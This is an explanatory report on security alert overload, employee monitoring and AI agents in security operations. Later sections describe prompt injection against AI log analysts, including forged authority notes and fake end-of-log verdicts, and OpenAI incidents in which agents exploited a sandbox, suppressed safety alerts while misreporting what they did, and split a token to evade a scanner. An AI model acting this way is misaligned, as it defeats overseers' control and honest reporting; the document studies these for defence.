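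The reviewers found the full base-rate fallacy in only 10% of the papers. But when Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the researchers who wrote them, 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that the fallacy is frequent in security research.

To show how much a pitfall can matter, Arp and colleagues reran a test of Kitsune, an intrusion detector that combines 13 autoencoders and measures 115 features of each packet. The test data recorded an infection spreading through a small network of cameras and similar devices. For comparison, they counted packets in each ten-second window and flagged any count outside the usual range. This rule caught 99.6% of the attack traffic with no false positives, while Kitsune caught 87.3%. The attack changed the traffic so much that a simple packet count could detect it, so the test gave no reason to prefer Kitsune.

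The review covered many kinds of security research, including work on malicious phone apps, and its papers are now several years old, but newer work has the same problem. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a similar review of security research that uses or studies language models, found at least one pitfall in every paper, and the papers discussed fewer than one in six of those pitfalls.

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, checked how researchers score one popular kind of intrusion detector. These detectors build a provenance graph, a map of which program started which other program, opened which file or contacted which address. ThreaTrace, one of the nine they audited, scores a precision of 0.938 on a standard data set, but only seven of its 994 alarms were on items labelled as part of the attack. The high score comes from a rule that gives credit for labelled items within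 two links of an alarm and ignores false alarms within two links of a labelled item.

An alarm's closeness to an attack is weak evidence that the detector found it, though someone could defend the rule because an alarm next to a malicious file still leads the analyst to the file. Moon and colleagues tested this reasoning on another detector and found that its false alarms were often close to the attack, but so were harmless items of the same type that had raised no alarm. Their audit relies on the benchmark's labels, which may be incomplete.

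They also show why a low measured false positive rate can come from the test setup rather than the detector. A common method sets the threshold at the highest score seen in a quiet period. If harmless activity stays the same, the chance that a new harmless item exceeds the threshold is one in N + 1, where N is the number of items scored in the quiet period. With 10,000 items, a million new ones would produce about 100 false alarms. To reach the even-odds rate above, a company would need to score about 55,000 items in the quiet period. On one machine, when Moon and colleagues scored only part of the quiet day, the typical number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464 with the same detector and test data.

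Company data are a harder test. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, ran five provenance detectors on records from customers of two commercial security services, which cover about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. In one attack, intruders had broken into more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. On one of those machines, the detectors had on average a 61% chance of ranking a malicious item above a harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. On another machine, where activity changed every day and no attack was under way, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items.

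Two of the detectors show the trade-off between catching malicious activity and limiting false alarms. Nodlink caught 86% of the malicious processes in the mining attack but also flagged almost 40,000 harmless ones. Orthrus flagged, on average over ten runs, nine malicious items out of 31,729 and nine harmless ones. One correct flag can be enough to expose an attack, but in a second case, a data theft, Orthrus found nothing. Raising the threshold solves the base-rate problem only if the attack still scores above it.

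Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to decide exactly which kind of attack a detector should find and to build it for that. The company data give this advice some support. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues found that the detector they examined most closely did better on data sets where malicious items differed more from harmless ones in the features it measures. They suggest finding the difference first and designing the detector around it. Nodlink, which analyzes the wording of commands, did well against the miners because they encoded their commands in a way that ordinary programs on that machine rarely did.

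A narrow detector also needs to run in the environment it was trained in. When the team trained detectors on one machine and ran them on another, the ranking measure fell by 27% on average, and by 38% when they moved between Windows and Linux. Narrow detectors leave gaps in coverage, so Google runs other defences alongside Facade.

### The alerts that reach the analysts

Analysts confirm that the burden is real but describe it differently. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security operations centre staff and interviewed 21. The survey respondents confirmed that their tools have high false positive rates and that staff have to check the alerts by hand. In an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues (2019), the 18 participants complained about the volume of alerts but did not consider false positives a serious problem.

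The two views are compatible once "false" is defined. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed attributed most false positives to benign triggers. A benign trigger is a correct alert about an event that has an innocent explanation. For example, a tool may flag weak encryption on an old server that the company knows about and is about to retire. A more accurate detector would still raise that alert.

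Yang and colleagues measured the load at one centre, the nine-person security team of a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. They had 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and the investigators' reports on the attacks that succeeded. A network tool with a set of rules raised these alerts, so the figures describe the general load on a security team and not the output of anomaly detectors alone. The team received about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, when it had tighter rules and an automatic block on addresses that set off certain alerts. For the second period, the researchers sorted the alerts by cause:

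| Cause of the alert | Share of 14.4 million alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Attack that failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Only 1,114 alerts, about one in 13,000, came from successful attacks. Companies the centre had hired to test its defences set off 2.7 million alerts, and failures in the logging system set off another 2.6 million. Yang and colleagues had to work through the categories with two of the centre's analysts, partly because staff had not documented all the legitimate scanners on the network.

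The tool also missed attacks. Eleven succeeded during the study, and the network alerts did not reveal four of them. Account owners discovered two of these, and other people or tools discovered the other two. Lowering the thresholds to catch such cases would produce more alerts, when the team already could not read them all. Even an attack that triggers alerts can go unrecognised for hours. Attackers broke into a database server at 03:42 one morning in November 2021, and the first alert came at 03:44, but an analyst did not recognise the attack until 07:11. By the end of that day the centre had received 17,839 alerts, of which 1,101 came from the break-in.

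These results come from an open research network, and a bank's would differ. Recent figures for other organisations come mostly from vendor surveys. Cybersecurity Insiders' *Restoring SOC Team Confidence Amid Waves of False Positives* (2025) repeats two figures from Vectra AI: 62% of alerts are ignored for lack of capacity, and 71% of staff fear missing a real attack. These figures fit the academic studies, but Vectra AI sells detection tools and so benefits from the conclusion.

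When the centre in Illinois checked its alerts in stages, the automatic block handled 44.9% of them without human help, which left about 13,800 a day. Yang and colleagues also found support for using several signals at once. They scored each machine by how rare its mix of alerts was that day, and all three successful attacks they could examine this way stood out. Three attacks are too few to estimate how often the score would miss one.

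Grouping helps because many alerts repeat one another. In the mining attack that Xiao, Jiang and colleagues studied, Nodlink's 67,000 or so flags involved only 433 distinct programs, 112 of them malicious. The team also wrote a filter that groups similar processes and treats the very common ones as false alarms. On the machine with constantly changing activity, it cut Nodlink's false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. It also let the analyst check only one process from each group, which reduced the work by two-thirds. That machine was not under attack, so the test could not show whether the filter would also hide an attacker who ran the same program many times.

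Analysts' verdicts can also improve a detector. *IDSForge* (2026) describes a now common setting in which a detector learns from harmless traffic alone and operators confirm false positives as it runs. Feedback can also help with attacks that a tool has missed. At the Illinois centre, somebody used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency without triggering a network alert. The team then wrote a rule for that behaviour, which later caught an insider doing the same.

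However, feedback can mislead a detector when the analysts' verdicts are wrong. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a field study in which 12 employees of one security operations centre judged real alarms from their own systems. They were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct reason. If analysts with that error rate judged the 1,018 alerts in the example at the start of this section, they would dismiss about three of the 18 real ones and pass on about 170 of the 1,000 false ones. A detector that learned from those verdicts would receive about three attack events labelled as harmless.

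### When the intruder is part of the baseline

An attacker can corrupt a baseline even if analysts make no mistakes. Axelsson warned that an attacker might teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. The thief in the previous section did this slowly after the detector was running. An intruder who arrives before the detector can do it more easily.

The accountant in the earlier example averaged 40 files a day and had an alert threshold of 76. If a thief was already using her account when the company collected the data for her profile, and copied 50 extra files every second day, her average would become 65 and the standard deviation about 28, which would raise the threshold to 148. A day with 90 files, her usual 40 plus the thief's 50, would then score 0.9, compared with 4.2 against a clean profile. The larger standard deviation accounts for more of the rise in the threshold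 than the higher average does.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues reported one such case. Before any detector was running, an attacker had installed a program that sent data out of a customer's Windows computer, so the four days of training data contained the attack. Four of the five detectors then did about as well as chance at ranking malicious items. Nodlink still caught 95% of the malicious processes, because they were rare even in the training data. This is consistent with Facade's tolerance of a few planted attack events.

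The team also tried training on data from a test computer that they knew was free of attacks. One detector then caught every malicious item but also flagged 95% of the harmless ones, because the customer's ordinary work, like the attack, differed from the training data.

Regular retraining has the same difficulty. Detectors become less accurate as their training data ages. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic from the same recordings, the false positive rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, which means up to 60% more false alerts. Retraining brings the rate down again, but each new round of training data may teach the detector to treat an intruder's activity as normal. Security teams can lower this risk by removing known attacks from the data, comparing a user with colleagues whose accounts the intruder does not control, and testing each new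 model on old attacks before deploying it. How often they need to retrain depends on what the profile contains. Facade, which does not rely on names, still worked with a year-old model.

### The employees in the profiles

A false alarm can lead to an investigation of someone whose behaviour is being profiled. Ten investigations a day, the rate in Google's test, is about 2,500 in a working year. Unless dishonest colleagues are common, nearly all of those investigations concern people who have done nothing wrong.

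False alarms fall more heavily on some people than on others. In the company data, about half of the false alarms from two of the detectors came from activity that was known but rare. When a detector profiles people, the rare activity may be a night shift, a part-time schedule, a change of role or a week working from a parent's house. In a peer-group comparison, somebody whose work differs from the team's will look suspicious for as long as the difference lasts. To clear an alert, an analyst may have to read the person's records or talk to a manager about the person, and both can reveal things, such as an illness, that the employer had no reason to know.

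The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Employers have to tell staff about the monitoring and may not freely reuse the data for other purposes, such as measuring how hard people work. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, so a company that dismissed somebody based on a risk score, with no human judgement, would be in legal trouble.

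The European Court of Human Rights set out how to balance monitoring against employees' privacy in Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017). A company had read an engineer's messages on a work account and dismissed him for private use. The court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the company had warned him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring. It told national courts to consider how far the monitoring went, what justified it, whether a milder method would have worked and how it affected the employee. In Germany, an employer also needs the agreement of the works council, which staff elect to represent them, before it introduces technology that monitors their behaviour.

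Employers in the United States have more freedom. New York State, for instance, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, but the notice does not limit what the employer may then collect.

Some privacy protections hinder the security team little. The researchers at the Illinois centre did most of their analysis on scrambled network addresses, and only those who worked closely with the security team saw some of the real ones. A company can do the same with names, showing an analyst a code until the evidence justifies looking up the person. Collecting less personal information, however, usually makes it harder to tell a thief from an unusual colleague. Even Facade, which ignores the contents of documents, needs to know whom each employee meets.

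## What do language models add to the work of a security operations centre?

Filtering and grouping reduce the number of alerts, but somebody still has to investigate the rest. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes that work at one university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts for about 14 months. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab, pasting them into the next and waiting, and only a small part judging whether an event was an attack. Language models suit this copying and searching because they can read records in many formats and write their own searches.

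### How an AI agent investigates an alert

Suppose an agent receives the 03:12 alert about the accountant's sign-in from Brazil. Systems differ in the details, but the work usually follows this order.

1. Read the alert. The software around the model supplies the alert, instructions on how the centre investigates, and a list of tools the model may use.
2. Gather context. The model requests the reputation of the Brazilian address and the accountant's job, devices and planned absences.
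3. Query the logs. It writes a search for everything the account did after 03:12. The result shapes the next search: if the account opened the payroll folder, the model looks for files copied from it.
4. Compare with earlier cases. A search of closed tickets may show that a colleague's sign-in from Brazil last month came from a company phone whose network routes its traffic through São Paulo.
5. Write a verdict. The model labels the alert benign, malicious or uncertain and lists the records that support the label.
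6. Respond. It recommends ending the session and resetting the password, or does so itself if its operators allow that.

Banstola and colleagues built the Companion, an assistant that works this way on network alerts. It checks an outside address against services that collect reports of malicious addresses, and searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it. Then it looks up which device was using that machine's address at the time and who registered the device, with each lookup depending on the one before.

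Language models are less often used to compare alerts with earlier cases. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners thought AI would be more useful for triage, the first sorting of alerts, if it had access to past alerts, but none reported having a system with that access.

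An agent can also look for malicious activity that existing alerts missed. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes one that Microsoft runs for tens of thousands of customers. It starts from an incident, which is a group of related alerts, and builds a timeline of the surrounding activity. It then generates questions and collects evidence for and against each possible explanation, excluding the original alerts from the evidence so that they cannot bias the answer. It raises a new alert only if it finds malicious activity that the existing alerts do not cover.

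### How much the AI does alone

| What the AI does | What a person does | What an error can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a command or summarises an alert | Investigates and decides | A misleading start |
| Searches the logs and drafts a report | Checks the draft and decides | A wrong draft that the analyst accepts |
| Closes alerts it judges harmless | Investigates the others | A real attack that nobody sees |
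| Locks accounts or disconnects machines | Reviews the action afterwards | Interrupted work |

Most recorded use falls in the first row. Singh and colleagues analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one company sent to GPT-4 over ten months. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), 31% of the queries were about understanding commands and 22% about writing or editing text.

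The Companion belongs in the second row. Its tools can only read data, so a failed run wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the centre's systems. Microsoft's phishing agent belongs in the third row. Employees report suspicious emails, the agent closes those it judges harmless, and analysts see only the others. Bono (2025) tested the agent for Microsoft in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

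Practitioners disagree about whether to automate responses to threats. One security chief whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated parts of the response with a language model. An analyst argued that acting late is riskier than locking the wrong account, since an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another thought automated action too risky, and a manager said that blocking a partner's domain or isolating a critical server by mistake disrupts the business. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that a wrong defensive action in a medical or industrial system can be as disruptive as an attack.

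These positions are compatible if software's permission to act depends on the action. Software can end a single session at three in the morning because that is easy to undo, but a person should approve disconnecting a hospital server, which is hard to undo. Most of the practitioners wanted assistance rather than automation for decisions about incidents.

### Analysts with and without AI

Much of the experimental evidence comes from companies that sell the tools. Bono, who works at Microsoft, had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without AI and saw the emails in random order. A second saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious first. A third saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had arranged them.

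Analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, in a workflow where nobody reviewed the emails the agent cleared and on a set of 93 emails where it made no mistakes. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the cleared emails, and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono also calculated the result for an agent with 80% precision and recall, close to Microsoft's own measurements, and a queue in which 20% of emails were malicious. Analysts would then find 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute. With an agent of that accuracy, recall did not differ significantly from that of analysts without AI.

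The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alerts by hand or with a product from Dropzone AI. Those using the product were 45% and 61% faster on the two alerts and 22% and 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI supported the study, though the association states that the company had no influence on its content. Because both alerts deserved investigation, the results are also weak evidence of how the product would perform on a queue in which nearly every alert is harmless.

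Banstola and colleagues observed real work instead, with funding from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Six experienced analysts chose to use the Companion on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. They used part or all of its draft in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%.

The three main users closed tickets in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. Before the trial, the first had estimated about 15 minutes for a usual ticket by hand and the second 10 to 20. The third had estimated eight minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so that analyst's times show no clear gain. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30–50%, based on the analysts' own estimates. The study measures whether analysts accepted the drafts, not whether the drafts were right, because nobody reinvestigated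 the tickets independently.

The disagreements show that the model lacked local knowledge. It rated 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 concerned the same tunnelling service, which looks suspicious in a log but which students ordinarily run on a university network. The analysts knew this, but no database the Companion could search contained it. A manager told Thurner and colleagues about a similar case, in which a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. An AI analyst therefore needs access to written local knowledge, such as maintenance schedules and lists of approved software, before it can clear many of the benign triggers that fill the queue.

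### AI investigators on their own

An agent that works without a person has to find the evidence as well as weigh it. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack, with a searchable store of the surrounding logs. All five designs used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The best design closed 40.4% of the attack alerts as harmless, and the worst closed 70.2%.

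Much of the failure came from how the agents handled searches that found nothing. One design, which chose each search based on the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty and 30.3% when at least one returned records. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong name. Asking a model to review its own work made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

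Tsegai and colleagues then built a system with separate roles. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict. Another, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A third decides, and it needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly passed on 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone did nearly as well, with an F1 score of 0.917 against 0.952 for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the improvement may therefore come from how the first agent gathers and records evidence, and less from the debate.

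The test was easier than it sounds, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of websites. The system missed all three alerts from another kind of scan, and one of the two from an intruder gaining administrator rights. In a second scenario with more varied attacks and 337 alerts, it missed about one in 20 attack alerts.

The harmless alerts that the system passed on give it a false positive rate of 1.2%. At the Illinois centre, where about 13,800 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking, that rate would leave analysts with roughly 160 false alerts a day. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an investigating agent caught 461 of 475 real attacks (97%) but raised a false alarm on 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%), a rate that would leave the same centre with some 3,700 false alerts a day. *SIR-Bench* gives 85–90% detection as typical for experienced analysts, but that range comes from general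 operational data and not from people who worked on the same cases.

In the largest live test, 208 customer organisations graded 1,088 alerts from Microsoft's agent over 120 days, and 80.1% were correct. These grades don't show which attacks the agent missed, so Freitas and Gharib also hid some of the alerts in ten complex incidents and checked whether the agent could find the hidden activity. With GPT-5.4, it had a precision of 97% and a recall of 66%. Its F1 score was 0.78, up from 0.65 with GPT-4.1, so results from older models probably understate what current ones can do. An investigation took a median of 28 minutes and cost $2.04 in model use.

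All these agents start from an alert or an incident. Hunting through raw logs without one is harder. An updated version of *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a 2026 benchmark by Chona and colleagues in which agents had to find malicious events in Windows logs without hints. The leading models they tested did badly.

### The case for speed

In November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks using autonomous hacking tools had risen since September. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the tools search for systems reachable from the internet and quickly try lists of weak passwords. Within minutes, they can find a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC also warned that the volume, intensity and duration of such attacks could overwhelm organisations, according to Folha de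 Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

People working through a queue are slower. The database break-in at the Illinois centre went unrecognised for nearly three and a half hours. An agent that takes 13 seconds, or even 28 minutes, could have reported it much sooner if it reached the right verdict.

The NCSC's findings support faster response, but they more strongly support fixing basic security problems. The attackers used no new weaknesses, and the NCSC stressed that established security measures still work. A strong password, for example, stops a guessing tool however fast it runs. The NCSC's annual review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services (ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations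 already had’*). The UK is also planning a national system of automated defence through Cyber Shield, a five-year programme (techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*).

### When analysts stop checking

Bono's trial also measured how analysts perform when the agent is wrong. For some malicious emails, he replaced the agent's verdict with a false "not malicious" and a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while those without AI missed 17%. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, the two groups did about equally well.

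Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails that the agent has cleared, because they tend to agree with it. That follows for productivity, but analysts' tendency to agree also means that human review may catch far fewer wrong closures than managers expect. If no one reviews the cleared emails, the workflow catches no wrong closures at all.

The practitioners interviewed also feared over-reliance, rating it the most serious of five risks, above invented facts and data leaks. One manager said it develops when staff find that the tool works, skip one review because that is easier, and then skip more until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. Tiredness and time pressure encourage this, and they are common in a team that needs AI to cope with its alerts.

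The evidence on lost skills is weaker because it consists of expectations. One analyst predicted that centres would train a generation of staff who could not work without the tools. Some practitioners noted that only experts reliably spot a model's errors, although juniors have the most to gain from its help. Many analysts learn the job by doing triage, so automating it could leave fewer people able to check the automation.

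Good design can make a model's work easier to check. Analysts barely used the Companion until it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which let them quickly confirm a lookup without repeating it. A separate program takes the screenshots, so the model that writes the report cannot invent them. But in one report the Companion named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, which the analyst discovered by asking where the name had come from. Those users were experienced, though, and the tool was experimental. Banstola and colleagues expect that trust might change once managers officially approve such a system.

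### Attackers can write to the AI analyst

Someone who cannot sign in to a company's systems can still put text in its logs. A web server records the page a visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request, and a mail server records each username that somebody tries. An attacker chooses all of this text, as well as every word of a phishing email, and an AI analyst reads it alongside its own instructions. Prompt injection is text placed in such material so that the model treats it as an instruction.

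Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added injected text to synthetic records of attacks and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A plain command to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack benign. A false claim of authority, such as a note in the name of the security administrator, succeeded 68% of the time when there was no defence. Summaries were more vulnerable, and a forged end-of-log marker followed by a fake verdict distorted 96% of them. The distorted summaries mostly left out or understated the attack and rarely labelled it benign, so a check for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of them.

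The defences reduced the number of successful attacks but did not stop them all. Averaged over all attacks and tasks, 26.6% succeeded without a defence. Marking log fields as untrusted data cut this to 17.3%, adding a filter for suspicious phrases cut it to 13.2%, and combining the marking with a fixed set of permitted answers cut it to 11.8%. These averages include types of injection that almost never worked. With marking and fixed answers, the forged marker still distorted 38% of summaries, and false authority fooled the classifier 33% of the time, compared with 15% with marking alone. Limiting the model to a short list of answers does not help if the injected text has already changed how it reads the evidence.

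Pandey and Bhujang tested one old model with no access to tools. *LogJack* (2026) tests eight models from seven providers, acting as agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems and can often run commands. It also tests commercial filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and an open-source one. Log formatting defeated all of these filters when they screened the models' input.

Because filters let some injections through, designers also limit what a deceived agent can do. The Companion can call only a fixed set of read-only functions. Microsoft's agent has to answer in a fixed format and support each alert with evidence, although Freitas and Gharib give no figures on how well this withstands a deliberate attack. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes a tool that uses a model to write programs that search logs. The programs run in isolation without outbound network access,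 and the paper suggests human review before they touch critical logs. Such limits can prevent theft and sabotage, but an injected instruction can still make a read-only agent call an attack harmless, and that verdict stands if nobody looks at the alert again.

### Checking the AI analyst's work

An AI analyst can fail without visible fault, so it needs monitoring like the systems it watches. A centre can record every search the agent makes and every reason it gives, and review any alert the agent closed after its searches found nothing. The centre can also treat the agent's account as a valuable target, since the agent can read most of what the centre can.

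Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts is a slow way to find missed attacks. If a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, 20 of them from attacks, and the agent wrongly closes two of the 20, an analyst who rechecks 100 closed alerts a day will find a wrong closure about once in 50 days. Planting known attacks in the queue exposes misses sooner. With five planted a day and the same 10% miss rate, the analyst will see a miss about every two days, and if recall falls from 90% to 60%, misses will rise to about two a day. Analysts should also recheck alerts without seeing the agent's verdict, because those in Bono's trial caught far more wrong clearances when they had not seen it.

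The planted cases can include log entries with injected instructions. Planted cases cover only the attacks and wordings people have thought of, so the centre should also track the share of each type of alert that the agent closes. If that share suddenly rises for one type, the company may have made a harmless change, or an attacker may have found a phrase that gets the agent to close alerts.

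## Why is ordinary monitoring not enough when the monitored software is AI?

Companies also give agents ordinary office work, where a serious mistake can leave the same records as routine work. Nearly half of organisations give agents access to mailboxes or messaging platforms, according to a survey of 501 US IT and security staff by IRONSCALES, which sells email security. Suppose the accountant in Leeds has an agent that reads her mail and files and can send messages from her account. In March she asks it to send the payroll summary to the auditors. The company changed auditors in January, but her address book still lists the old firm, and the agent sends the summary there.

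Nothing in the logs looks wrong. The session was valid, the account had permission to open the payroll folder and to write to outside addresses, and the accountant had written to that firm dozens of times. She learns of the mistake a week later, when the new auditors ask for the file.

### What ordinary monitoring takes for granted

A conventional program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so a tester can mostly rely on the result of a single run. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks among the likely ones at random. The agent may therefore choose the right firm on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday for the same request. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives this variability as one reason to keep measuring AI systems after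 launch.

Suppose the agent picks a wrong recipient once in 200 requests. A tester who tries 50 requests has a 78% chance of seeing no errors, and would need about 600 error-free trials to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200. If the company's agents send 500 documents a day, two or three a day will go to the wrong recipient. Repeating a failed request, a standard way to investigate a fault, will usually produce the correct recipient.

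When a conventional system starts to behave differently, analysts look for a recorded change, such as a new version or an altered setting. An agent's behaviour can change without one, for example because the supplier replaced the model, a manager reworded the agent's standing instructions, or the mailbox filled with messages about a new subject. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes an earlier baseline or test out of date.

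In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured drift by tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive OpenAI model releases. The rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more during the life of one release than between one release and the next, although the largest shifts came with new releases. They caution that OpenAI also edited the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. Monitoring teams therefore have reason to record such edits as carefully as new versions.

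A third assumption is that commands and data are separate. A mail server will deliver a message that reads "delete all files" without deleting anything, because its commands are in its code. A language model receives its instructions and the mail as one stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. The old auditors' last message might have ended with a request to send all payroll documents to their address, and the agent might have treated it as an instruction.

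An AI agent can act on the wrong instructions even when there is no attacker. In a case from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), researchers told an internal model to post the results of a programming benchmark only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the isolated environment that should have blocked outside access. A filter for malicious text would have found nothing, because the benchmark's instructions were harmless. In the IRONSCALES survey, 77% of respondents said that an agent or AI tool had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, but this figure doesn't separate attacks from cases without an attacker.

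Behavioural analytics also assumes that each account represents one person. As the Cloud Security Alliance points out, agents often work with shared credentials or inherited permissions. The mail server's log therefore lists the accountant as the sender of the payroll summary, even though the agent sent it. Sharing an account also distorts her baseline, much as a thief's activity can. If the agent opens an extra 400 files under her name every other day, her alert threshold rises from 76 files a day to about 840. A thief could then copy 700 files on one of the agent's idle days without triggering an alert.

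Even when analysts know that an AI agent was involved, they may not be able to tell which one. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* cites a security chief who gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Analysts can see the network traffic from such a machine and still struggle to identify the agent behind it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job.

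Finally, access controls determine whether an account may do something, and monitoring usually treats any permitted action as proper. The accountant needs to read payroll files and email outside firms, so her agent can do both. Whether the agent should have sent this document to this firm depends on what she asked it to do, and the mail server never receives her request.

OpenAI disclosed a more serious example in October 2026. A researcher asked an agent to gather employee feedback from Slack without posting anything there. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent applied that instruction to automatic safety alerts too and had them suppressed, then reported only that no messages had been sent. A sequence of actions can also be improper even when each step looks acceptable. In another OpenAI case, a scanner blocked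 a model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program ran.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026 by Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, draws on three online workshops and a review of 87 papers published up to June 2025. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal employees, one with 26 outside specialists, and one with 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Most participants came from outside government. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table below applies these categories to the accountant's agent.

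| Category | What monitoring should establish | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system still works as intended | Do documents reach the right people? |
| Operational | Service is consistent across the infrastructure | Are the links to mail and files working? |
| Human factors | People can understand the system, and its output is good | Does the accountant see the recipient before a document goes out? |
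| Security | The system resists attack and misuse | Did text in an incoming message steer the agent? |
| Compliance | The system follows laws, standards and policies | May this firm receive staff pay data? |
| Large-scale impacts | The system promotes human flourishing | Are staff better off for having the agent? |

Conventional monitoring tools mostly cover the operational category. An agent that sends the payroll summary to the wrong firm in two seconds does well on operational measures. But the mistake is a functional failure, probably a compliance failure, and also a security failure if a planted message caused it. In many companies, three different teams would be responsible for these failures. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and workshop participants asked who should do the monitoring and who should fix the problems it finds.

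Several of the obstacles in the publication follow from the broken assumptions. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and how far a system could stray from them before somebody should act. They also described a shortage of ground truth, the records people have reliably marked as right or wrong, which are needed to calculate recall and precision. After a break-in, investigators can often establish which events belonged to the attack, but checking 500 documents a day would mean asking the employees who requested them. A reviewer who checked 20 a day would find about one wrong recipient every ten days, and in that time the agents would have misdirected about 25 documents.

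The evidence is also scattered. The mail server records the message, the file store records the opened folder, the agent's software records its tool calls, and the supplier of the model may hold the model's written reasoning. An analyst would have to join these records to learn that the accountant had asked for something else. Collecting them creates a privacy problem, which participants also raised, because checking whether a document went to the right place can mean reading the accountant's mail.

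Unlike ordinary software, an AI system may behave differently when it is being monitored. A mail server, for example, works the same way with logging on or off. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Balesni and colleagues that a model could appear cooperative while observed and pursue other goals when it is unlikely to be caught. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, raised a related concern in its 2026 risk report. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may understand their testing and monitoring better than its researchers believe, which would weaken confidence that the models cannot exploit gaps in monitoring.

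Rao and colleagues document what practitioners and researchers find difficult, so their work does not show how often monitoring fails. Their literature review also ended before the 2026 incidents at OpenAI.

### What counts as normal for an agent

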